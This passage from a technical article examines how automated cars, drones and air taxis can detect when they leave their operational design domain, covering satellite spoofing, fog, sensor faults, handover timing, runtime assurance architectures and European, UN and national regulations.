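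Spoofing is the greater risk because crews may not notice it immediately, according to EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026). If a spoofer lowered the satellite-derived altitude of DLR's drone by 40 m, the monitor would compute a height of 40 m for a drone flying at 80 m and return "inside".

Comparing satellite and inertial positions reveals sudden changes. An accelerometer that reads 0.02 m/s² too high causes a position error of only 1 cm in the first second, so a sudden 500 m jump in the satellite position must be wrong. A slow change is harder to detect. If a spoofer moves the false position away from the true one with an acceleration of 0.01 m/s², the false position is off by 18 m after a minute, but the inertial position may by then be off by 36 m. Software that keeps correcting the inertial position with satellite data makes detection even harder,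 because the false data gradually shift both positions.

EASA looks for successive positions that imply a physically impossible speed, and advises crews to compare satellite time with other clocks. A careful spoofer can keep both the positions and the time plausible. A laser altimeter is a better check on height because it uses no satellite signals, but it can't show whether the drone is inside its geofence.

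EASA also recommends that backup systems not rely on satellites. Designers can easily overlook such a dependency. For example, a monitor that predicts sun glare may take its position and time from the satellite receiver, and a one-hour error changes the sun's calculated hour angle by 15 degrees. The same receiver may set the clock that timestamps the camera images.

A receiver can remain faulty after the interference ends. In data from about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often needed more than 30 minutes to recover. EASA warns that positions and altitudes can be misleading later in the flight, for instance during the approach. A monitor should therefore keep treating the position as unknown until it agrees with an independent reading.

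False positions also trigger false terrain warnings, which have led some pilots to climb steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, reports that pilots sometimes have to switch the warnings off. A crew that does so loses a system that might have warned them of real terrain.

EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future. In the short term, the plan relies largely on procedures and ground-based radio beacons. Small drones and cars usually can't use those beacons, so they need other checks, such as altimeters, wheel speed or mapped landmarks.

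### Lidar in fog

A lidar can measure fog, but fog also weakens the echoes it receives from other objects. If visibility is 50 m by the 5% definition, the extinction coefficient β is about 0.06 per meter. An object 50 m away then returns exp(−2 × 0.06 × 50), or about 0.25%, of the light it would return in clear air.

Fog may return more light than the object does. When it does, the simulation methods in *FogDrive* (2026) and *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) replace the object's echo with a phantom point closer to the car. In the most difficult fog in *Fog-FWL*, the object's echo was among the three strongest peaks for only 34.9% of the beams that should have detected an object. A lidar that outputs only three echoes per beam would miss the object on the other 65% of those beams.

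This failure is partly useful to an ODD monitor, because many nearby points and few distant ones suggest fog. A lack of distant echoes alone could also mean the road is empty. A map can help distinguish the two cases. If it shows a large road sign 80 m ahead and the lidar doesn't detect it, the cause is probably something in the air or a lidar fault, unless a truck is blocking the view or somebody has removed the sign.

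Radar works on a different physical principle from lidar, so it can be used to check the lidar. *FogDrive* leaves its radar data unchanged even in dense fog, because adding a fog effect would create an error that real radars don't have. If the radar detects a truck and the lidar doesn't, the monitor can flag the lidar as possibly impaired, but it can't distinguish fog from a broken laser. A self-test that sends a pulse along a path inside the lidar could rule out a broken laser, but it wouldn't detect dirt on the outer cover, because the pulse never reaches the cover.

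### Dirty covers and small samples

Dirt spread evenly over a lidar's cover weakens echoes by the same factor at every distance, whereas fog weakens distant echoes more. If the cover lets through half the light in each direction, every echo falls to a quarter of its strength. The monitor calculates β from the ratio between the fog signals from 40 m and 20 m, which stays the same. A lidar that records the full waveform can therefore distinguish this dirt from fog as long as enough light gets through, but a monitor that only counts weak echoes can't.

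Engineers also lack an agreed way to state how much dirt is too much. Robinson, Chan and Donzella's *Perception Sensors for CAM* summarizes a 2022 workshop whose participants noted that dirt on a lens, unlike rain, has no intensity scale. One suggested measure combines the thickness of the dirt with the share of the sensor it covers.

Without such a scale, a monitor can still test whether cleaning helps. If the car washes the cover and the echoes become stronger, dirt was probably weakening them. If nothing changes, the cover may be clean or scratched, or the washer may be empty. Comparing two sensors is of limited help, because spray from a truck can coat the camera, lidar and radar covers within seconds.

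A working rain sensor can still give a poor estimate because it samples so little glass. Suppose it samples a 20 cm² patch, and rain falls at 1 mm/h in drops 2 mm across. If the car is parked and the patch lies flat, a drop hits the patch about every 7.5 seconds on average, and about one in four 10-second periods passes without a hit. Averaging over a minute captures about eight drops, typically varying by about three, but it also delays the estimate.

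The wipers can be used to test the rain sensor, which should briefly give its dry reading after each wipe. If it doesn't, the blade may be worn or the sensor may have come loose from the glass. Lidar echoes from raindrops and the sound of water in the wheel arch provide independent evidence of rain. None of these checks detects a heavy shower a kilometer ahead.

### Old maps, shifted cameras and late readings

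Suppose a construction company has dug a pit 15 m deep since the terrain map was surveyed. When a drone is 60 m above the floor of the pit, its computed height is only 45 m. The monitor accepts this height even though the drone is 10 m above its detector's limit. A recent publication date on the map doesn't rule out this error, because the survey may be years older.

A laser altimeter would read 60 m. The disagreement shows that something is wrong, but the error could be in the satellite altitude instead of the map. The timing of the divergence can help identify the cause. If the altimeter reading jumps by 15 m at the edge of the pit while the satellite altitude and barometer stay steady, the ground height has changed, not the drone's altitude. A gradual landfill produces no such jump.

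Calibration faults are harder to notice because the readings look normal. If a hard landing bends a camera bracket by 12 degrees, the IMU on the airframe still reports a level drone, and the monitor accepts a camera angle outside the 10-degree limit. Before takeoff, software could check whether a marker on the landing pad appears in the expected place in the image. That check would miss a bracket that bends in flight, but a second IMU mounted on the camera would detect the change unless it also came loose.

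Interpolating between time-stamped readings helps only if the time stamps are right. If software stamps an attitude reading when it arrives instead of when the IMU measured it, the stamp might be 0.3 seconds late, which causes a 6-degree attitude error if the drone is rotating at 20 degrees per second. Software can look for the delay by comparing the rotation measured by the gyroscopes with the rotation visible in the video. In steady flight there is no rotation to compare, so the delay can go unnoticed until the drone maneuvers.

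A frozen sensor may repeat its last value with new timestamps, so a check for old readings won't catch it. Real readings usually vary slightly, so a long series of identical values is suspicious. But identical values may be normal if the sensor rounds its output coarsely.

### Missing readings

Software can mistake a missing reading for evidence that conditions are outside the ODD, when it may only show that the sensor couldn't take a measurement. For example, a laser altimeter over smooth water may receive no echo and output 0. If the software treats this as a height, it will register the drone as below 20 m, and a drone that climbs in response could leave its ODD. The sensor should therefore send a separate signal for "no measurement".

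The monitor needs a rule for missing or late readings. If it treats them as "inside" the operating conditions, the detector stays available but may be used in the wrong conditions. Treating them as "outside" avoids that risk but makes the detector unavailable more often. The better choice depends partly on why the reading is missing.

Suppose fog is present for 200 of 10,000 minutes. One fog sensor fails at random, 5% of the time. Another fails in 80% of foggy minutes but only 1% of clear ones, for example because it loses all its echoes in dense fog:

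| | Random failures | Failures mostly caused by fog |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy minutes without a reading | 10 | 160 |
| Clear minutes without a reading | 490 | 98 |
| Probability of fog when the reading is missing | 2% | 62% |
| Cost of treating unknown as inside | 10 minutes of use in fog | 160 minutes of use in fog |
| Cost of treating unknown as outside | 490 clear minutes lost | 98 clear minutes lost |

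If the sensor fails at random, a missing reading doesn't change the probability of fog. When fog is present 2% of the time, treating minutes without a reading as outside the operating conditions excludes 49 clear minutes for every foggy one. That can still be worthwhile if an error could kill someone. If fog causes most of the failures, treating those minutes as inside the operating conditions lets the system operate in the fog the sensor was meant to detect.

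Treating an unknown condition as outside the permitted range isn't always safe, either. An air taxi that aborts its landing because of a failed sensor still has to land somewhere, and its battery limits how long it can look for an alternative. For some conditions, the vehicle can assume the worst plausible value and continue more cautiously. For example, a car whose rain sensor has failed can slow to the speed it would use in rain.

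### How far ahead a warning has to reach

Even a correct reading can come too late. Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and its driver needs 10 seconds to take over. A sensor that measures only the air around the car can't detect a fog bank until the car enters it, so the driver would take over 300 m into the fog. If the monitor also waits 2 seconds to confirm the reading, the distance grows to 360 m. If the fog bank is only 200 m deep, the car leaves it before the driver has taken over.

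A forward-facing lidar that detects the edge of the fog from 100 m away gives 3.3 seconds of warning, only a third of the handover time. Ríos Insua and colleagues recommend forecasting far enough ahead to cover the driver's reaction time plus a buffer. Their example forecasts ten half-second steps, or 5 seconds, which would be too short for this driver.

The car can reduce the distance by braking as soon as it detects the fog. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it slows from 30 to 10 m/s in 10 seconds and travels 200 m instead of 300 m. But it needs information from farther away to complete the handover before the fog begins.

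### Weather services, roadside stations and other vehicles

Weather services give the earliest warning. An operator can use a forecast to decide whether to delay a flight or choose another route, and the monitor can use it to set the starting probability of fog. However, forecasts usually describe areas several kilometers across, and fog can fill one valley while the next stays clear. Airports typically publish routine observations every 30 or 60 minutes, with extra reports when conditions change sharply.

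Roadside weather stations can miss fog in the gaps between them. If stations are 20 km apart, a fog bank 500 m long has only a 2.5% chance of covering one. Even if a station detects the bank, the reported location may soon be wrong, because fog that drifts at 2 m/s moves 600 m in five minutes. Extra stations in valleys and on bridges, where fog often forms, would help more than evenly spaced ones.

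Vehicles ahead can report conditions on the road itself. If 600 cars per hour travel in one direction and one in twenty sends reports, a reporting car passes any given point every two minutes on average. If that car reports fog and its message takes 5 seconds to reach a car 2 km behind, the second car still has about a minute before it reaches the fog, enough for a calm handover. At night, with 60 cars per hour, the average gap between reporting cars is 20 minutes, long enough for a fog bank to form unnoticed.

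Reports from other cars can be crude. A car may send only that its rear fog lights are on or that its stability control has intervened. Spoofing may also cause it to report the wrong position, which would place the fog on the wrong road. A digital signature can prove which car sent a message, but not that its sensor readings were correct.

Outside sources are better at showing that conditions ahead are bad than that they are good. A report of fog 2 km ahead is a reason to slow down or prepare a handover. A missing report could mean clear air, no recent traffic or a lost connection, so the monitor should treat the conditions as unknown.

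### Responses to leaving the ODD

The vehicle's options depend on how much time it has and which functions still work:

| Response | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A limit is near and an attentive person can act | People may ignore frequent warnings |
| Slowing | Detection range or grip has fallen | Traffic behind may not slow down |
| Switching to a simpler function | Another method works with the remaining sensors | It may depend on the same failed sensor |
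| Handover | A driver is ready and has enough time | The driver may be unable to see either |
| Safe stop | Nobody can take over in time | Other cars may hit a stopped car in fog |

Nolte and colleagues argue that an automated vehicle should adapt its decisions to what it can still do, for example by driving more slowly when its sensors' range falls. Because such decisions can take seconds, they argue that it may also need a separate fallback layer that reacts much faster to critical errors. They object to designs that can only switch between normal and degraded operation, because the normal driving software then can't use the monitor's findings to adjust its behavior.

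An established aviation design uses a safety monitor to transfer control from a complex function to a simpler recovery function. Torens and colleagues extend this idea to checking the inputs of a neural network. They also describe an earlier system in which a neural network keeps an aircraft on the centerline, and a monitor switches to another network or a traditional controller if the first network's performance deteriorates. An air taxi that finds people on its landing site aborts the landing and may fly elsewhere. If satellite jamming caused the aircraft to leave its operating conditions, the recovery function must be able to reach the other site without satellite positioning.

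A safe stop can use less road than a handover. A car braking from 30 m/s at 3 m/s² stops in 10 seconds and 150 m, half the distance it would travel at full speed during a 10-second handover. But a stationary car in a foggy traffic lane is a hazard, so it may be safer to continue slowly to the shoulder or an exit if the remaining sensors allow it.

Before handing control to the driver, the car also has to estimate whether the driver is ready. Ríos Insua and colleagues propose using readings such as head position and blinking. The sensor that provides these readings can also fail, for instance when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes.

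### Rapid switching

Switching back and forth between automated and manual driving can be more dangerous than staying in either mode. Suppose a car at 30 m/s meets a patch of fog every 600 m, or every 20 seconds. If it requests a handover at each patch and takes control back in each gap, the driver steers for only about 10 seconds at a time and may lose track of who is in control. Separate thresholds for leaving and re-entering the ODD won't prevent this, because visibility really does change. The car should leave the driver in control until conditions have stayed good for several minutes and the driver chooses to switch the system back on.

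The verdict can also change when the vehicle hasn't moved. Suppose a drone hovers 40 m above the ground near a building that intermittently blocks satellite signals. Whenever the signals disappear, the software uses the drone's barometer, which gives the height above the takeoff point. If the takeoff point is 12 m lower than the ground below the drone, the barometer reads 52 m and the verdict changes to "outside". When the signals return, it changes back to "inside".

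To avoid this, the software can keep the last satellite-based height and add only the change the barometer measures. The height then stays at 40 m while the drone hovers. This works only if the last satellite-based height was right, so if the drone has an altimeter, the software should first check that height against it.

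## What do regulators and standards require?

The main European and UN rules for automated vehicles require the vehicle to recognize when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD), but they leave the choice of sensors to the manufacturer. EASA does much the same in its aviation guidance. A manufacturer may therefore check the conditions with cameras alone if it can show that this works, but showing it is difficult.

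### Aviation guidance

EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning on March 6, 2024, according to Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. It is guidance rather than law, and covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Three of EASA's objectives matter most for an ODD monitor:

- DA-03: define the parameters that make up the ODD of the machine-learning component.
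- EXP-05: monitor during operation that the inputs stay within the ODD's range and distribution.
- SRM-02: provide independent means of reducing the risk that remains.

DA-03 comes before any monitoring, because a monitor can check only the parameters that somebody has written down.

EXP-05 combines a check that each reading is within the ODD's range with a check that the readings as a group match the training distribution. Suppose a detector's ODD runs from 20 to 50 m, but 95% of its training images come from below 40 m. A drone that spends its whole flight at 48 m passes the range check, but its readings as a group are distributed very differently from the training data. The monitor can check the range with one reading but needs a series of readings to check the distribution. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) likewise summarizes the guidance as mandatory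 supervision of the environmental conditions, plus a check that they match the training distribution.

SRM-02 concerns independence, which can mean several things. A conventional program that checks the camera image is independent of the neural network but still relies on the camera, whereas an altimeter is independent of both. EASA doesn't prescribe an altimeter, so developers have to argue that their own solution is independent enough.

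EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. On November 10, 2025, it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA wrote these specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to build the framework into the rules for individual areas of aviation (Bailey, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). Waller's slides also list a third issue of the concept paper and an extension to "advanced automation". An air taxi that decides by itself whether to land would probably need that extension.

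A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which was still in preparation when Torens and colleagues described it in 2025. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) presents its approach as a cornerstone of that standard. The approach sorts data into categories, such as nominal data, edge cases and outliers, to work out how each could affect the surrounding system and what design would limit the harm.

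### Runtime assurance

Traditional aviation standards require engineers to show before deployment that software is safe. ASTM F3269-21, from the standards body ASTM International, offers another route for functions too complex for that. Its architecture has four parts:

1. A complex function does the work, for example a neural network that steers an aircraft along the runway centerline.
2. A safety monitor compares the function's outputs with limits that engineers set in advance.
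3. A switch transfers control if the outputs cross a limit.
4. A simpler recovery function takes over.

The limits have to leave room for the recovery. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 10 m/s on a runway 45 m wide, with its outer wheels 4 m from the aircraft's centerline. An outer wheel reaches the runway edge when the aircraft is 18.5 m off center. If the network steers the aircraft 20 degrees off course, it drifts sideways at 3.4 m/s. A recovery function that needs 3 seconds to stop the drift could let it move another 10.3 m, so the monitor must switch before the aircraft is 8.2 m off center.

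Torens and colleagues describe such a taxiing system, TaxiNet, whose monitor uses computer vision, position sensors and inertial sensors to look for large deviations. This monitor reacts after the aircraft has deviated, whereas an ODD monitor on the inputs could trigger the same switch earlier, when the light or the camera angle leaves the permitted range and before the network steers badly. Torens and colleagues found little written about this use of the architecture. Most applications monitor outputs, and work on inputs usually stops at checking signals for consistency and cleaning up the data.

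With this architecture, engineers have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function work, instead of proving that the network is always right.

### Automated lane keeping

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane until they ask the driver to take over. It has been in force since January 22, 2021, and the UN lists 57 parties to it. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, which was also the limit for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot when it was introduced. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum to 130 km/h.

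Bad weather is one of the regulation's examples of an "unplanned event", which requires the car to ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must perform a minimum risk maneuver, such as stopping. The car must also continuously check for failures and monitor its sensors' detection range, the distance at which they can reliably recognize a target. A camera that passes an electronic self-test can still have too short a range in fog.

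The car's permitted speed depends on its sensors' capability and the current environment, so the car must slow down when fog shortens its detection range.

United Nations Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, is much more lenient. It permits systems that may not recognize certain environmental conditions, because the driver remains in control throughout. Driver assistance includes systems that need constant supervision, such as Tesla's FSD.

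### Driverless vehicles in the EU

The most detailed duties appear in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which is in force. It covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in parking facilities. The vehicle must determine whether the conditions for starting hold, detect when one of them no longer does, and anticipate exits from the ODD. The manufacturer sets the ODD, but the conditions that the vehicle must recognize include:

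- rain and snow;
- time of day;
- light intensity;
- fog and mist;
- road and lane markings;
- the category of road;
- the geographical area, where applicable.

The regulation does not specify a sensor for any of the listed conditions. The list is not exhaustive, and it omits temperature and road grip. If a manufacturer's operational design domain (ODD) excludes icy roads, the general duty to detect when ODD conditions are not met also covers ice.

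At the boundary of its ODD, the vehicle must carry out a maneuver that ends in a safe stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It can't hand over to a driver while moving, because vehicles with both manual and automated modes may switch between them only at a standstill. The monitor can therefore give a shorter warning than a handover would need.

The regulation mentions cameras and GPS, but not as ways to check the ODD. Its examples of critical situations include low sunlight that dazzles cameras. Vehicles must also record GPS coordinates and the time for events such as collisions and the start of an emergency maneuver, so they already have the data to calculate the sun's position. But leaving the ODD is not one of the listed events, so the vehicle makes no separate entry for an exit that the monitor misses.

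The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, added rules for automated valet parking in March 2026. If a parking vehicle only appears to leave its ODD, for instance because of a temporary position error, it may continue once the system confirms that the vehicle is inside the ODD. This avoids needless stops, but the amendment sets no time limit for the confirmation, and a vehicle at the maximum parking speed of 30 km/h covers more than 8 m every second.

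### The new UN regulation

On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to member countries on July 30 as draft Regulation 185, and it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries object.

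The regulation relies more on manufacturers' safety management, safety cases and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict pass-fail tests, according to the committee reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A parallel global technical regulation also requires simulations, track tests and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

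Much of the detail will depend on guidance the UN is still writing. A draft on how to interpret the rules and what evidence to provide was due before a UN working party in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarizes SAE's proposed wording for what happens after an ODD exit. The vehicle would have to aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not its design includes a person who can take over.

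### National rules and a common vocabulary

Some countries have their own requirements. According to the transport ministry's DGITM (2022), France's traffic code requires a system to request a takeover when its conditions of use no longer hold or it predicts they probably won't hold for the rest of the maneuver. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on July 30, 2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, GlobalAutoRegs reports. China's representative told the UN working party that its rules build on the global draft but are more detailed.

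The United States does not require approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which contain no general requirement to monitor an ODD and do not specify a sensor for doing so. Manufacturers must report certain crashes, and NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. Its Tesla investigation is meant to determine whether there is one. The agency therefore usually examines a monitor only after something has gone wrong. In January 2026, the US representative said that the country intended to publish the global draft for public comment.

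ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, provides a common taxonomy for writing an ODD. It groups conditions into scenery, environment and moving objects such as other traffic. This makes a manufacturer and an authority more likely to mean the same thing by "fog", but the vehicle still needs a way to detect it.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | On leaving the ODD | Sensor required for the check |
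|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Monitor the range and distribution of inputs | None |
| ASTM F3269-21 | Published standard | Switch to a recovery function | None |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | Request a takeover, then minimize risk | None |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | Detect, anticipate and stop | None |
| UN Regulation 185 | Awaiting adoption | Stop in a safe location (proposed guidance) | None mentioned in the committee reports |
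| ISO 34503 | Published standard | No duty; vocabulary only | None |

### Can a manufacturer rely on cameras alone?

None of these requirements forbids a camera-only check. Using nothing but camera images is hardly practical under the EU regulation, though, because the vehicle must recognize the time of day and, where applicable, its geographical area, for which the obvious sources are a clock and a satellite receiver. The manufacturer could use camera images alone to check rain, fog and light.

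The manufacturer would then have to convince the approval authority. The European Commission requires, among other things:

- a list of every variable that the system senses, with its working range and its effect on the vehicle's behavior;
- a hazard analysis that covers wrong or missing understanding of the surroundings;
- an account of how the system stays safe when dust, water, ice or bad weather affects its performance;
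- proof that perception is robust against faulty sensor data and adverse conditions;
- physical tests, because simulation alone is not enough.

For a fog check, the first item means stating the range of visibility over which the camera's estimate works. During the tests, the authority may also introduce faults or bring the vehicle to the limits of its ODD. The regulation lists redundancy and diversity, such as a second system that performs the same task in a different way, only as examples of possible design measures.

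The manufacturer must also show that the system adds no risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The scenario-level comparison matters because an overall average can hide poor performance in fog, as it can in Tesla's crash record.

Road mileage alone can hardly provide this proof. One possible target the regulation suggests is no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. To show that with 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death, which would take 1,500 vehicles five and a half years at ten hours a day each. If fog were present for 1% of that time, the same proof for fog alone would take the fleet centuries.

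A targeted test of the monitor is much more manageable. If engineers collected 300 independent cases in which fog made the detector fail, and the camera-based check raised an alarm in all of them, they could say with 95% confidence that the check misses fewer than 1% of such failures. Three hundred frames from one fog bank would not count as independent cases. Engineers would also need to measure the fog's density with a visibility meter or similar instrument, so a manufacturer that leaves the extra sensor out of its cars would still need one for its tests.

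### Required results or required sensors

The UN forum and the European Commission both chose to require results rather than particular sensors. Carmakers support this, and their international association, OICA, welcomed the new UN rules. One argument for common rules is that they make trade easier. Officials quoted in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expect them to prevent "fragmented national approaches". Countries would find it harder to agree on a list of compulsory sensors.

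There is also a good technical argument for requiring results rather than particular sensors. Radar works in fog but can't measure it, and a law requiring lidar might allow models that don't record the waveform needed to measure fog. Sensors also change faster than regulations. If Musk was right that no suitable high-resolution radar existed in 2021, a law requiring radar then would have made carmakers use a poor one.

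None of the regulators discussed here advocates requiring a second type of sensor. EASA's independence objective comes closest, but it does not specify how to achieve independence. Electrek's editor disputed Musk's reasons for omitting radar from Tesla's cars but did not propose a law requiring it.

The case for requiring independent sensing is still serious, because a camera-based check can fail for the same reason as the detector it supervises. An inspector can also easily confirm that a car has a lidar, whereas judging a safety case takes expertise and access to the manufacturer's data. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer keeps the detailed hazard analysis and only has to make it available for inspection. The authority spot-checks it, and outsiders don't see it. Manufacturers also have a reason to argue that cameras are enough, because fewer sensors cost less.

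The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* supports the UN rules but calls them the beginning of an evolving framework. A useful next step would be to require evidence of how often the detector and its check fail together. Under that requirement, a camera-based check could pass if it reliably caught the detector's failures, but a radar that added nothing in fog would get no credit. The requirement would fit naturally in the UN's draft guidance on evidence.
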